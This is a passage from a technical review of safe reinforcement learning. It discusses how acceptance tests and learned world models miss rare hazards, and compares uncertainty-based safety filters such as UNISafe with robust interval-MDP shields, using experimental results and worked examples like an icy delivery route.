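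With the wall 8 units from the origin, 1.1% of random runs touch it, and a test of 40 random runs misses it about 63% of the time. The planner with the faulty model drove right in every episode, hit the wall and stayed there. It never updated its model, so it planned to drive through the wall at every step. Its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with the true dynamics.

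The second system is a pendulum with a hard stop at a certain angle. The third is a plane with two sticky circular patches between the start and a large reward. To compare the three systems, Aguilar Martín divides the return lost with the faulty model by the advantage that a planner with the true dynamics has over random actions. Over 100 episodes per system, the results were 1.01 for the cart, 1.00 for the pendulum and 1.04 for the patches, so the planner with the faulty model lost essentially the whole advantage. A value above 1 means that its average return was lower than that of random actions. For the cart, this happened because a few lucky episodes raised the random average, and the planner with the faulty model still did better than random actions in 86 of the 100 episodes.

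The acceptance test rejected a harmless error more often than it rejected a missing hazard. A cart model with twice the true drag failed all 300 tests, although the error did not change the planner's return. The model without the wall passed 66.7% of the time, close to the 66.2% that the formula predicted. Varying the tolerance between 0.3 and one billionth did not change how often a test run revealed the missing wall, because the models with and without the wall agree exactly until the cart hits it, and then differ by far more than any of these tolerances.

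Aguilar Martín then had LLMs write programs for the cart and the pendulum from descriptions that left out the wall or the stop. In 20 separate sets of cart runs without a collision, all 20 programs passed, and all 20 led the planner into the wall. A linear equation fitted to runs without a collision also passed at the strictest tolerance and predicted that the cart would go through the wall, so the problem isn't limited to LLMs.

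When the runs did include a collision, the LLMs usually worked out the rule. They wrote it exactly in 105 of 111 programs, whereas in the board game they had never learned the tiebreak from examples. Two of the other six programs contained makeshift rules that fitted only some of the collisions, and the test rejected them. The remaining four had the correct stop plus an invented one in a place that the sample runs had not reached, and they passed. (For a yes/no shield, inventing an obstacle is the less worrying kind of mistake.)

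In 156 attempts with sample runs that touched a sticky disc or square, the same LLMs never produced a program that described the two-dimensional region correctly. The most common mistake was to treat everything beyond a straight line as sticky. The data were often good enough, since an ordinary least-squares fit of a circle found the centre and radius to within a tenth of the radius in 12 of 20 samples. When the runs started from points around the patch, the fit succeeded in all 20 samples, but the LLM still failed in all 20. When given the shape and the centre, it calculated the radius correctly every time. The acceptance test correctly rejected every program in the first 76 of the 156 attempts, so the problem there was the model fitting.

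The acceptance test for each program used the same runs that the LLM had used to write it. Aguilar Martín later checked the programs on 40 fresh runs each. Of 650 programs that had passed the first test, including many written from complete descriptions, 40 failed. In 39 of those, every error occurred at contact with a wall, stop or patch. But of 60 programs whose original runs contained no such contact, 25 passed the fresh test too. For this kind of omission, adding a second test of 40 runs has the same effect as starting with 80 runs. With the wall at 8 units, it lowers the chance of missing the wall from about 63% to 40%.

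### Why the agent finds what the test missed

In both papers, the test runs use random actions, while the planner searches for the most rewarding plan. If a model omits an obstacle, plans that run into the obstacle look better than they are, so the planner is more likely to choose them.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an omitted hazard costs $c$ whenever an agent meets it, and each test run has probability $r$ of revealing it. If the agent behaves as in the test runs, it also meets the hazard with probability $r$ per run, and the expected loss per run is

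$$c\,r\,(1-r)^N$$

An acceptance test of $N$ independent runs misses a hazard with probability $(1-r)^N$, where $r$ is the chance that a run meets it. If the deployed agent meets the hazard at the same rate and loses $c$ when it does, its expected loss per run is $c\,r(1-r)^N$. This loss is largest at $r=1/(N+1)$, where it is 0.9% of $c$ for $N=40$. It stays small because the test nearly always catches common hazards and the agent hardly ever meets very rare ones. But if the agent seeks out the place where the hazard lies and meets it in every run, the expected loss is $c\,(1-r)^N$, which rises towards $c$ as the hazard becomes rarer in the test runs.

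On the cart, Aguilar Martín measured little overlap between the test runs and the planner's search. Passing the test can rule out, with high confidence, an error as large as the missing wall's, but only in the region that the test runs cover well enough. Just 1.9% of the states and actions that the misled planner looked up in its model were in that region. The guarantee also assumes that the true dynamics and the model both change gradually, so that a small change in state or action causes at most 5.77 times as large a change in the prediction. The true dynamics jump at the wall, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

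The harm from an omission also depends on how the agent searches. A second planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, keeps the best ones and samples new plans near them. It lost almost nothing on any of the three systems, and it seldom simulated a plan that crossed the missing boundary. A planner that overlooks an imaginary distant reward can also overlook a real one, so this result doesn't show that the planner was cautious. Aguilar Martín tried only one setting of this planner, and a more thorough search might have found the fault.

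### From planners to shields

It is unclear how far these results carry over to shields. Aguilar Martín designed the three physical systems and the two game rules to have rare but decisive features, and says that the sequel doesn't establish how common such omissions are in systems specified by others. The evidence in both papers is experimental, and neither describes an accident in a deployed system caused by a transition missing from a learned model. The sequel argues, without an experiment, that a safety filter built on the accepted model would inherit the model's fault. A shield built from an independent safety specification would avoid inheriting that fault, although it may also block safe actions.

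A shield limits what the agent may choose but, unlike a planner, does not optimize for reward, so an unsafe permission does harm only if the agent uses it. Suppose an acceptance test consists of 10,000 ordinary trips, of which one in 100 takes the van's short route. With a crash probability of 0.002 per crossing, the test has an 82% chance of finishing without a crash. If the trained van takes the short route on every trip, it will crash about 20 times in 10,000 trips. If the long route is just as quick and the van never leaves it, the mistake in the shield does no harm.

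The planners in these experiments also couldn't learn from failure. A learning agent that got no reward for pushing against a wall would soon try something else. But learning is a much weaker safeguard against a hazard as rare as the ice in the van example.

Aguilar Martín also tested a remedy in which the planner marked each place where a prediction had been wrong and stopped considering plans that crossed it. One collision was enough on the cart and the pendulum, but with the patches at their farthest setting the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. This remedy would not prevent the van's first crash, because the planner marks a place only after a prediction has failed there.

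The repair for Beacon would need many more trials here. One competent game exposed the error in Beacon because the final round always came and the error always appeared in it. One trip by the trained van would certainly reach the short route but would reveal the ice with a probability of only 0.002, so the test would need 1,497 such trips for a 95% chance of revealing it. If one in 100 ordinary trips takes the short route, a test using ordinary trips would need about 100 times as many.

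If the agent learns inside the same model that the shield uses, neither has any record of the hazard. Training in the real environment helps only if the agent has experienced the danger, and it has no experience of actions that the shield has always blocked. This matters when a model update changes the permissions. In the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, every action typically seemed unsafe at first, and the first update usually produced a very different shield. If such an update wrongly permitted the van's short route, the van would have no bad experience of the route that would lead it to avoid it.

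## Whether the model's uncertainty reveals the missing hazard

A filter could also check at every step whether enough data supports its model's prediction, and refuse the action if not. This is easy with a table of counts, which shows how often the agent has tried each action. A neural world model, however, gives an equally definite prediction whether or not its training data contained anything similar.

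The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same records but start from different random weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same prediction where records are plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ where there are few or none. A filter can use how much they disagree as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the environment.

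*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds this idea into UNISafe, a latent safety filter that treats strong disagreement as if it were an accident.

### A car that jumps out of danger

In the first example, a simulated car moves at constant speed and must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learns from images and steering commands, but the car never enters the rectangle in the training runs. When the model predicts a path into the rectangle, the predicted car enters it and then suddenly appears somewhere safe. A filter that computes safety from such predictions will overestimate how safe it is to drive into the rectangle.

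The state after the jump looks ordinary, so a filter that checked only whether predicted states resemble the training data would accept it. UNISafe instead checks the transition, using the action and the state before the jump.

The ensemble has ten networks for the car and five for a robot arm. Each takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. These networks are separate from the world model and much smaller. Their disagreement, called the Jensen-Rényi divergence, is

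$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k),\qquad H(f)=-\ln\int f(x)^2\,dx$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. Subtracting the second removes the randomness that the networks agree on.

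For two networks that each predict a single number, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the score simplifies to

$$u=\ln 2-\ln\big(1+e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}\big)$$

The score is zero if the means are equal, however large $\sigma$ is. It is 0.38 if the means are two standard deviations apart, and it approaches 0.69 as they move further apart.

### What the threshold guarantees

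Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a threshold for excessive disagreement from held-out data. For the simulated arm, they kept 100 trajectories out of training. They found the disagreement score that only 5% of the transitions in each trajectory exceeded, then used the 96th smallest of these 100 scores as the threshold. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of its transitions will have scores above the threshold.

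This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions. It doesn't ensure that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, because the calibration uses no examples of them. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee and never raise an alarm. In one test with the car, the filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe at the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3, which makes false alarms rarer, increased that share to 56%.

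### Safety computed over state and uncertainty

The last step adds the disagreement to the definition of failure. If $\ell(z)$ is negative where a failure is visible in latent state $z$, $u$ is the disagreement about the transition into $z$, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold, the new safety margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

for some positive constant $\kappa$. It is negative if the state is a visible failure or if the networks disagree too much about how the car got there. The filter then computes safety values in the same way as an ordinary latent safety filter, but with this margin in place of $\ell$.

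The car's jump out of the rectangle now counts as a failure, provided the networks disagree about it. Since the safety value depends on the worst moment along the predicted path, the safe-looking state after the jump can't cancel out the failure. The filter also steers away early from states where every continuation leads to unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues propose that the robot should stop and ask for human help if the backup action is itself unfamiliar. In a demonstration, a robot following this rule kept running when one block had a new colour, but stopped when the camera images differed greatly from the training data.

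### Results on the car and the robot arm

In one test, the training data consisted of 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden region. UNISafe still kept the car safe in 97% of runs from random starting positions.

In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data contained 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones. The latent filter without uncertainty classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, where the car was still safe but facing the obstacle, it avoided the obstacle 63% of the time with the filter without uncertainty and 82% with UNISafe. Over all starting positions, the figures were 98% and 97%, so UNISafe's advantage was limited to the difficult cases. The researchers also helped UNISafe by using the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, where driving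 was safe but the model had little data.

More training data removed the advantage. The two filters' balanced accuracy was 50% and 84% without any random runs, but 97% for both with 500.

The simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row shows UNISafe with its score replaced by one that doesn't distinguish between lack of data and randomness.

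| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the simpler score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The simpler score led to slightly fewer failures, but over a quarter of the attempts timed out. When the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 49% for the latent filter without uncertainty and 22% for UNISafe.

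In a test with a real robot arm playing Jenga, the training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with the latent filter that did not use uncertainty, and in 8% with UNISafe. However, the block arrangement was fixed, and the replays tested unfamiliar or clumsy movements rather than familiar movements with a rare bad outcome.

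### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

Seo and colleagues warn that a model can be wrong even about transitions that count as familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this can defeat UNISafe. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they agreed on the same wrong prediction.

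A second method, a filter called ACoFi, also failed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) introduces ACoFi, which changes its intervention threshold as the robot moves, and reports fewer unsafe actions in tests than with fixed thresholds. ACoFi compares the safety value it gave to an action with a new estimate one step later, and intervenes more readily if the new estimate is lower. In the slippery zone, the new estimate was at least as high for several steps, so the threshold didn't change and the car crashed. Both estimates came from a value network trained inside the faulty world model, so they could agree while both were wrong about the real car.

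The van's icy short route is harder still, because the environment there behaves exactly as it did during recording. After 500 crash-free trips, the ensemble has plenty of data on the route, and all its networks predict a safe arrival. Training each network on a different random sample of the trips wouldn't help, since no sample can contain a crash that the records lack. A confidence interval for the crash probability would still reach up to 0.6%. The disagreement score doesn't reflect this remaining uncertainty, because it can detect actions the agent has rarely tried but not rare outcomes of familiar actions.

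Even a recorded crash may have little effect, because the score deliberately ignores randomness that all the networks predict, and each network describes the next state with a single Gaussian, which poorly represents a rare jump to a distant state. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that their filter considers the expected safety violation rather than the worst outcome.

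*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and adds a network that shifts the predicted distribution of next states within plausible limits. This could make a filter more conservative about outcomes to which the model assigns low probability. But if the model has learned nothing about ice, a crash on ice may fall outside those limits.

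The ensemble also misses anything the encoder fails to represent, because every network receives the same latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* makes the more general point that a proof of safety in the latent space doesn't automatically hold in the real system.

### How well uncertainty tracks prediction errors

There is good evidence that world models make many of their errors where data are scarce. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks. It sometimes replaced the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from its training data. In its predictions of the video game Pong, the ball could jump back into play after a point. Such errors were most common in rarely visited states.

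Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no extra networks. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent state changes. The second measures how much a prediction shifts during the last steps of its computation, and the third compares predictions made with different random numbers. On about 9,000 held-out video sequences, each signal's correlation with prediction quality had a magnitude of about 0.8.

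They also tested whether the signals could identify cases where the model ignored the agent's actions or predicted the future no better than repeating the last image would. Given one faulty case and one sound case chosen at random, the signals ranked the faulty one higher 87% to 94% of the time. However, the amount of movement in the scene did nearly as well, at 80% for ignored actions and 93% for poor predictions. The signals also predict overall image quality, which a crash that happens once in 500 trips would hardly affect.

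The same signals can guide data collection. On ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang chose actions for which the model's predictions looked unreliable, recorded 50 runs per task and trained the model further. The average score of a planner using the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Training on 50 expert or human runs per task instead gave 0.362, and training on 50 random runs gave 0.228. They measured these scores on just three episodes per task. In the real world, this method would deliberately send a robot where its model is least reliable, so it could cause the accidents that the filter is meant to prevent.

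Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that disagreement becomes less informative when a model predicts many steps ahead. They trained world models on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble much like UNISafe's. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, even though the predicted body positions moved further from those in the simulator over the 50 predicted steps. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agreed. The model also overestimated the rewards its planned actions would earn.

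This drift resembles the car's jump out of the rectangle. UNISafe has some protection against it, because a single step with high disagreement lowers the safety value of the whole path. But when Berger and colleagues started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error grew, so a filter would have had no step to flag. Although new camera images keep correcting the model while the robot is running, UNISafe learns its safety values entirely from predicted futures, which were up to 30 steps long in the arm tasks. Berger and colleagues didn't test a safety filter, and they describe their evidence for the drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

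### Becoming more cautious after an error

Cao and Bansal propose using the errors that a filter can observe directly. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_t$. When the next image arrives, the encoder infers the actual latent state $z_t$, and the distance between them is the prediction error, $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$. The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius, and evaluates a proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted next state:

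$$\bar V=\min\{V(z):\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le\min(q_{t+1},q_{\max})\}$$

Here $q_{t+1}$ comes from the model's errors so far, and $q_{\max}$ is a cap calibrated on held-out runs. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost normally. After large errors, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier. At the start, when there are few errors to use, the filter uses the full radius $q_{\max}$.

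The radius is large enough to cover a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of the past errors. After each step, the filter updates $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. In the arm experiments, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$. An error outside the radius therefore lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the next radius larger, and every error inside it raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. The radius tends towards a size that covers about 80% of the errors.

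In the slippery zone, the car kept travelling further than predicted. The radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the errors exceed the capped radius. With their settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that this happens on no more than 62% of the steps in a 100-step run. The limit falls towards 45% in longer runs. The proof assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and provides no formal guarantee of safety.

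### Results with error feedback

In the simulated arm task, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. They then made the model's predictions less accurate by changing the length of its time steps or giving it images that were up to four steps old.

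Under these changes, Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe's disagreement score repeatedly crossed its threshold, so it kept switching to the backup policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagreed so often because the task involved many kinds of contact and movement. Their filter also left more runs unfinished than it did under ordinary conditions. Since a stalled arm is less harmful than a broken vase, UNISafe was the better filter here if only safety matters.

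A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the latent filter without uncertainty and ACoFi were largely ineffective. The new filter still prevented many failures, and so did UNISafe, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. In the third condition, the model received images that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, and the best of the other three filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, UNISafe's networks still made similar predictions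 even though those predictions were wrong.

The replays used fixed sequences of actions, so they couldn't show whether UNISafe would have stalled as it had in simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

### When the first error is the accident

Feedback from prediction errors works only if an error appears while the robot can still avoid harm. The slippery car produced errors early enough, because it moved too fast for several steps before it reached the obstacle. A van might also produce early errors if the road gradually became more slippery and its wheels began to slip well before the bridge. The filter could then slow the van, provided braking still worked and the model's errors reflected the slipping.

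The van gets no warning on the short route, because the first large prediction error comes when the van hits the ice. The delivery robot has the same problem if it slips straight from the strip into the pit. A long series of accurate predictions also shrinks the radius, which makes the filter less conservative.

Past accidents wouldn't help much either. If one step in 500 has a large error, that error falls well within the 20% that the radius can exclude. Each such error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and four accurate predictions undo the change.

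The warning must also be visible to the robot's sensors. Kim and colleagues used an opaque bottle, so a filter relying on the camera would get no warning error until the rice came out. A filter would have to allow for ice before any sign of it appeared in its records or sensor readings to stop the van's first crash.

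## Shields that treat unobserved transitions as possible

After 500 crash-free trips on the van's short route, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to about 0.7%. (The 0.6% limit given earlier was one-sided.) A shield that plans for the whole interval instead of the observed frequency keeps the crash in its model even though none has occurred.

### A game against the worst probabilities

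An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability in place of a single number. A robust MDP is more general and allows any set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions for each state and action. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the model as a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary called nature then picks the distribution from the set that is worst for the agent. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee within $k$ steps is

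$$\bar r_k(s)=\min_{a\in A}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\bar r_{k-1}(s')$$

with $\bar r_k(s)=1$ for unsafe states and $\bar r_0(s)=0$ for all others. This is the recursion of the ordinary probabilistic shield with a maximum added. The shield permits an action if the sum, with nature's worst choice, is at most $\varepsilon$.

If the sets contain the true probabilities, nature can choose them, so the worst-case risk is never lower than the true risk. Every action that meets the risk limit in the game therefore meets it in the real environment.

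With intervals, the worst-case transition probabilities are easy to calculate. Every successor first gets its lower limit. The remaining probability then goes to the riskiest successor up to its upper limit, then to the next riskiest, and so on. At the junction, after 500 trips without a crash, the lower limit for a safe arrival is 99.26%. The worst-case probability of a crash is therefore the remaining 0.74%, far above the permitted 0.1%, so the shield blocks the short route.

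The worst-case crash risk can depend on how designers divide crashes into states. Suppose a route has two safe outcomes, and each occurred on 250 of 500 trips. Their lower limits are about 45.5% each, which leaves a probability of up to 9% for crashes. If the model has a single crash state, that state's upper limit keeps the risk to 0.74%. If the model lists 13 kinds of crash as separate states, each can have a probability of up to 0.74%, so the total can reach the full 9%. The worst-case risk is then 12 times as high, even though the records are the same. Designers can avoid this by merging all crashes into one unsafe state.

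Worst-case analysis usually picks the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, so on a road network the worst case can have ice on all the short routes at once. Linking these choices could be more realistic, but Suilen and colleagues report that even evaluating a given policy can then become NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

### What caution does to the safe route

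The van's long route never leads to a crash, but records alone can't prove this. With the same 95% interval, the shield blocks the long route until the records include 3,688 trips on it without a crash. After 500 crash-free trips on each route, the evidence for the two routes is the same, and the shield blocks both.

The short route has a crash risk of 0.2% per trip, so it has only about a 0.06% chance of passing the same test by completing 3,688 trips without a crash. Using observed frequencies gave a 37% chance of wrongly permitting the route after 500 trips.

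If the designers know that the long route has no arrow to a crash in the transition graph, nature cannot choose that transition, and the shield permits the route from the first trip. The short route still has an arrow to a crash, so the shield continues to block it.

The standard definition of an interval MDP allows for uncertainty about a transition's probability, but not about whether the transition is possible. As Suilen and colleagues explain, each transition must either have probability zero in every model the intervals allow or have a lower bound above zero. They mention that statistical model checking has ways around this requirement.

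Without a known transition graph, the crash risk that a shield must allow for grows with the number of steps. Suppose the long route takes 100 steps, each with a small possible crash risk. To keep the total at 0.1%, the upper limit per step must be about 0.001%, which requires some 369,000 crash-free trials of every step. A yes/no shield can't work this way, because if every action might lead to any state on the list, including an unsafe one, the winning region is empty and the shield permits no actions.

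### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a robust shield that also limits the probability of a violation over a complete run. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible successor state. An unsafe successor needs a budget of 1, and any other successor needs at least the worst-case risk from that state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

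This stops small risks from adding up. In the four-step chain described earlier, with a 10% risk at each step and 10% allowed in total, taking the risky action once uses up the whole budget ($0.1\times 1=0.1$). If the agent survives, the shield blocks the risky action at the three remaining steps.

The agent may also choose between actions at random. With a known graph and 500 clean trips, the worst-case risk of the short route is 0.74%, so under a risk limit of 0.1% the van can take it on up to 13.6% of trips. The true risk is then about 0.03% per trip on average. With the true probabilities, the shield would allow the short route on half of all trips. Random mixing meets the requirement only on average, since each trip on the short route still carries twice the permitted risk. Designers who want to limit the risk of every decision need the stricter rule.

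The researchers prove that every policy their shield allows stays within the limit whatever nature does. Under further conditions on the abstraction, they also prove that a shielded agent can earn almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe against nature. This seems to conflict with the proof in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee an overall limit and permit as much as possible. The likely explanation is that here the agent divides the budget itself, so its later permissions depend on its earlier choices.

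The guarantee holds in the real environment only if the true probabilities lie inside all the learned intervals. The researchers aim for 95% confidence in this, so they divide the allowed 5% chance of error among all transitions. One of their test environments is a grid with 225 cells and five actions. If every action in every cell might lead to any cell, there are 253,125 possible transitions, and each is allowed an error probability of about two in ten million. After 10 samples without a given transition, the upper limit on its probability is 80%. After 20,000 samples, it is 0.08%.

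### Four shields in six environments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four versions of the shield. One had the true model, and another used observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. The other two were robust versions that used Clopper-Pearson intervals. One of these was given the true transition graph. The other was given only a minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, which the software used to infer the graph with the stopping rule described earlier. Each learned version received between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action.

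| Environment | What counts as a violation | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast setting more than 50 times in a run | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | A randomly changing danger level rises above 20 | 50% |
| Gridworld | Stepping on a bomb | 50% |
| Gridworld, variant | After a bomb, not spending two steps in a row with a medic soon enough | 1% |
| Pacman | Meeting the ghost | 5% |
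| Pacman, slippery | Meeting the ghost | 50% |

Both robust shields met the safety limit wherever the researchers could build them, while the shield based on observed frequencies often broke its limit at small and moderate sample sizes. In slippery Pacman, the researchers couldn't build the robust shields from the smallest samples because the worst-case risk at the start already exceeded 50%. Robust shields built from small samples were far safer than required but led to low rewards. With more samples, the rewards approached those of the shield with the true model.

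These results provide little evidence about rare hazards. Four of the six requirements allow a violation in half of all runs. The random events in the environments are also common, and even a slip in one particular direction on the grid has a probability of 2.5%. Ten samples would contain no such slip 78% of the time, but 1,000 samples would almost always contain one. The van's ice, by contrast, would be missing from 1,000 samples 14% of the time.

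The safety tests also used few episodes. Even if none of the 45 episodes (15 for each of three random seeds) had a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability would be 6.4%, which is too high to confirm a limit of 5%, let alone 1%. In ordinary Pacman and the medic variant of the gridworld, the case for the robust shields therefore depends on the proof rather than the measurements.

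### A shield from a fixed set of records

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for operators who have old logs and no safe way to collect more. The method takes the logs of an existing policy, the lists of unsafe states and target states, and the transition graph. It uses these to build an interval MDP and a shield, then searches for a better policy among the actions the shield permits.

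Earlier methods for improving a policy from logs copy the old policy wherever an action has few records, which assumes the old policy is safe there. The shielded version first removes from the old policy the actions the shield blocks and redistributes their probability among the permitted ones.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. The shield helped most when there was little data. In a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the ten worst of the 1,000 shielded policies did better on average than the typical unshielded policy at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice between holes, the shielded policies from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Some of this safety with little data may come from the graph alone, since even without any data it shows which moves can't end in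 a hole.

The proof assumes that every state has at least one action within the risk limit. On Frozen Lake the limit was 20%. For an action that might lead to a hole, the intervals used here extend at least 20 percentage points above the estimate until there are about 120 records of that action in that state. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky ones, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

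In some tasks, the old policy with the shield applied did worse as the dataset grew. The researchers had chosen one risk limit that worked well for small datasets and used it for every dataset size. The limit was generous, but with little data the wide intervals made up for that. With more data the intervals narrowed, and riskier actions fell within the limit.

### Updating the shield while the agent learns

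Brorholt and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of shield during training, again with a known graph. The software counts transitions as the agent explores, and after every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

They compare three estimators. The first is the estimate with imaginary observations described earlier. The second uses Hoeffding's inequality to build intervals with a stated confidence. The third, linearly updating intervals, is the default. It starts with a wide interval and moves both ends towards the observed frequency as data arrive. This method adapts quickly but has no statistical guarantee for a finite sample.

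The table applies these methods, plain frequencies, and the Clopper-Pearson interval to the van's short route. Methods with a confidence level use a 95% interval for this one transition, and the default method starts from an interval with an upper bound of 1.

| Method | Highest crash probability after 500 clean trips | Clean trips before the shield permits the route |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 1 |
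| Clopper-Pearson interval | 0.74% | 3,688 |
| Imaginary observations | 1.7% | 8,982 |
| Linearly updating interval | 2.0% | 9,990 |
| Hoeffding interval | 6.1% | 1.8 million |

So a method without a guarantee can be more cautious than one with a guarantee. The Hoeffding interval is the most cautious by far, because it ignores how little a very rare event varies. (Both this paper and the offline one centre it on an estimate with imaginary observations, but the inequality concerns the observed frequency. Strictly speaking, the stated confidence doesn't follow. For a rare hazard the imaginary observations raise the upper limit, so the discrepancy adds caution.)

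Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations on five simulated tasks and repeated each run 100 times. They calculated the safety of each final policy exactly from the true model, so the results included rare violations that a test of 15 episodes could miss. The requirement was a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps.

The loss of reward from caution was clearest in a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned an average reward of 30.35. A shield with the true model reduced the unsafe episodes to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With the default robust shield, 3.9% of episodes were unsafe, about the same as with the true model, but the reward was only 8.27.

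In the aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the default shield, above the 5% threshold. The other plane moves at random, so the model needs more data than in the other tasks, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky action.

A shield can instead be optimistic, using the best probabilities in an interval rather than the worst. If the interval for a violation runs from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. The optimistic shields treated almost every action as safe from the start, which let the agent explore. As the aircraft task showed earlier, robust shields don't always produce the safest policies.

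When a hazard is rare, though, an optimistic shield repeats the original mistake. After 500 trips without a crash, the lower end of the van's interval is at or near zero, so the shield permits the short route, and only crashes can correct the estimate.

### When the shield blocks the data it needs

A robust shield blocks an action either because it is dangerous or because the agent has hardly tried it, and the shield does not distinguish between the two cases. Once the action is blocked, the agent gathers no more data on it, so the interval stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues mapped where the agent went in individual training runs of the antlion task, in which an ant must get around a predator. With the shield based on imaginary observations, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point. The robust shields let it reach the goal, but only along narrow paths.

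Their remedy is to ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in the antlion and gravity tasks. The remedy requires accepting some danger during training, and it can be slow. Suppose the shield blocks a route whose real crash risk is only one in a million. A van that chooses at random between two routes on 5% of trips would take the blocked one once in 40 trips on average. The default method needs at least 9,990 clean trips on that route, so the shield would keep blocking it for about 400,000 trips.

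More frequent updates don't reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the average reward in the antlion task fell from 5.27 to −10.74, and the share of unsafe episodes rose from 4.5% to 9.7%. In the gravity task, the same change eliminated unsafe episodes but also reduced the reward.

### Who supplies the list of possibilities

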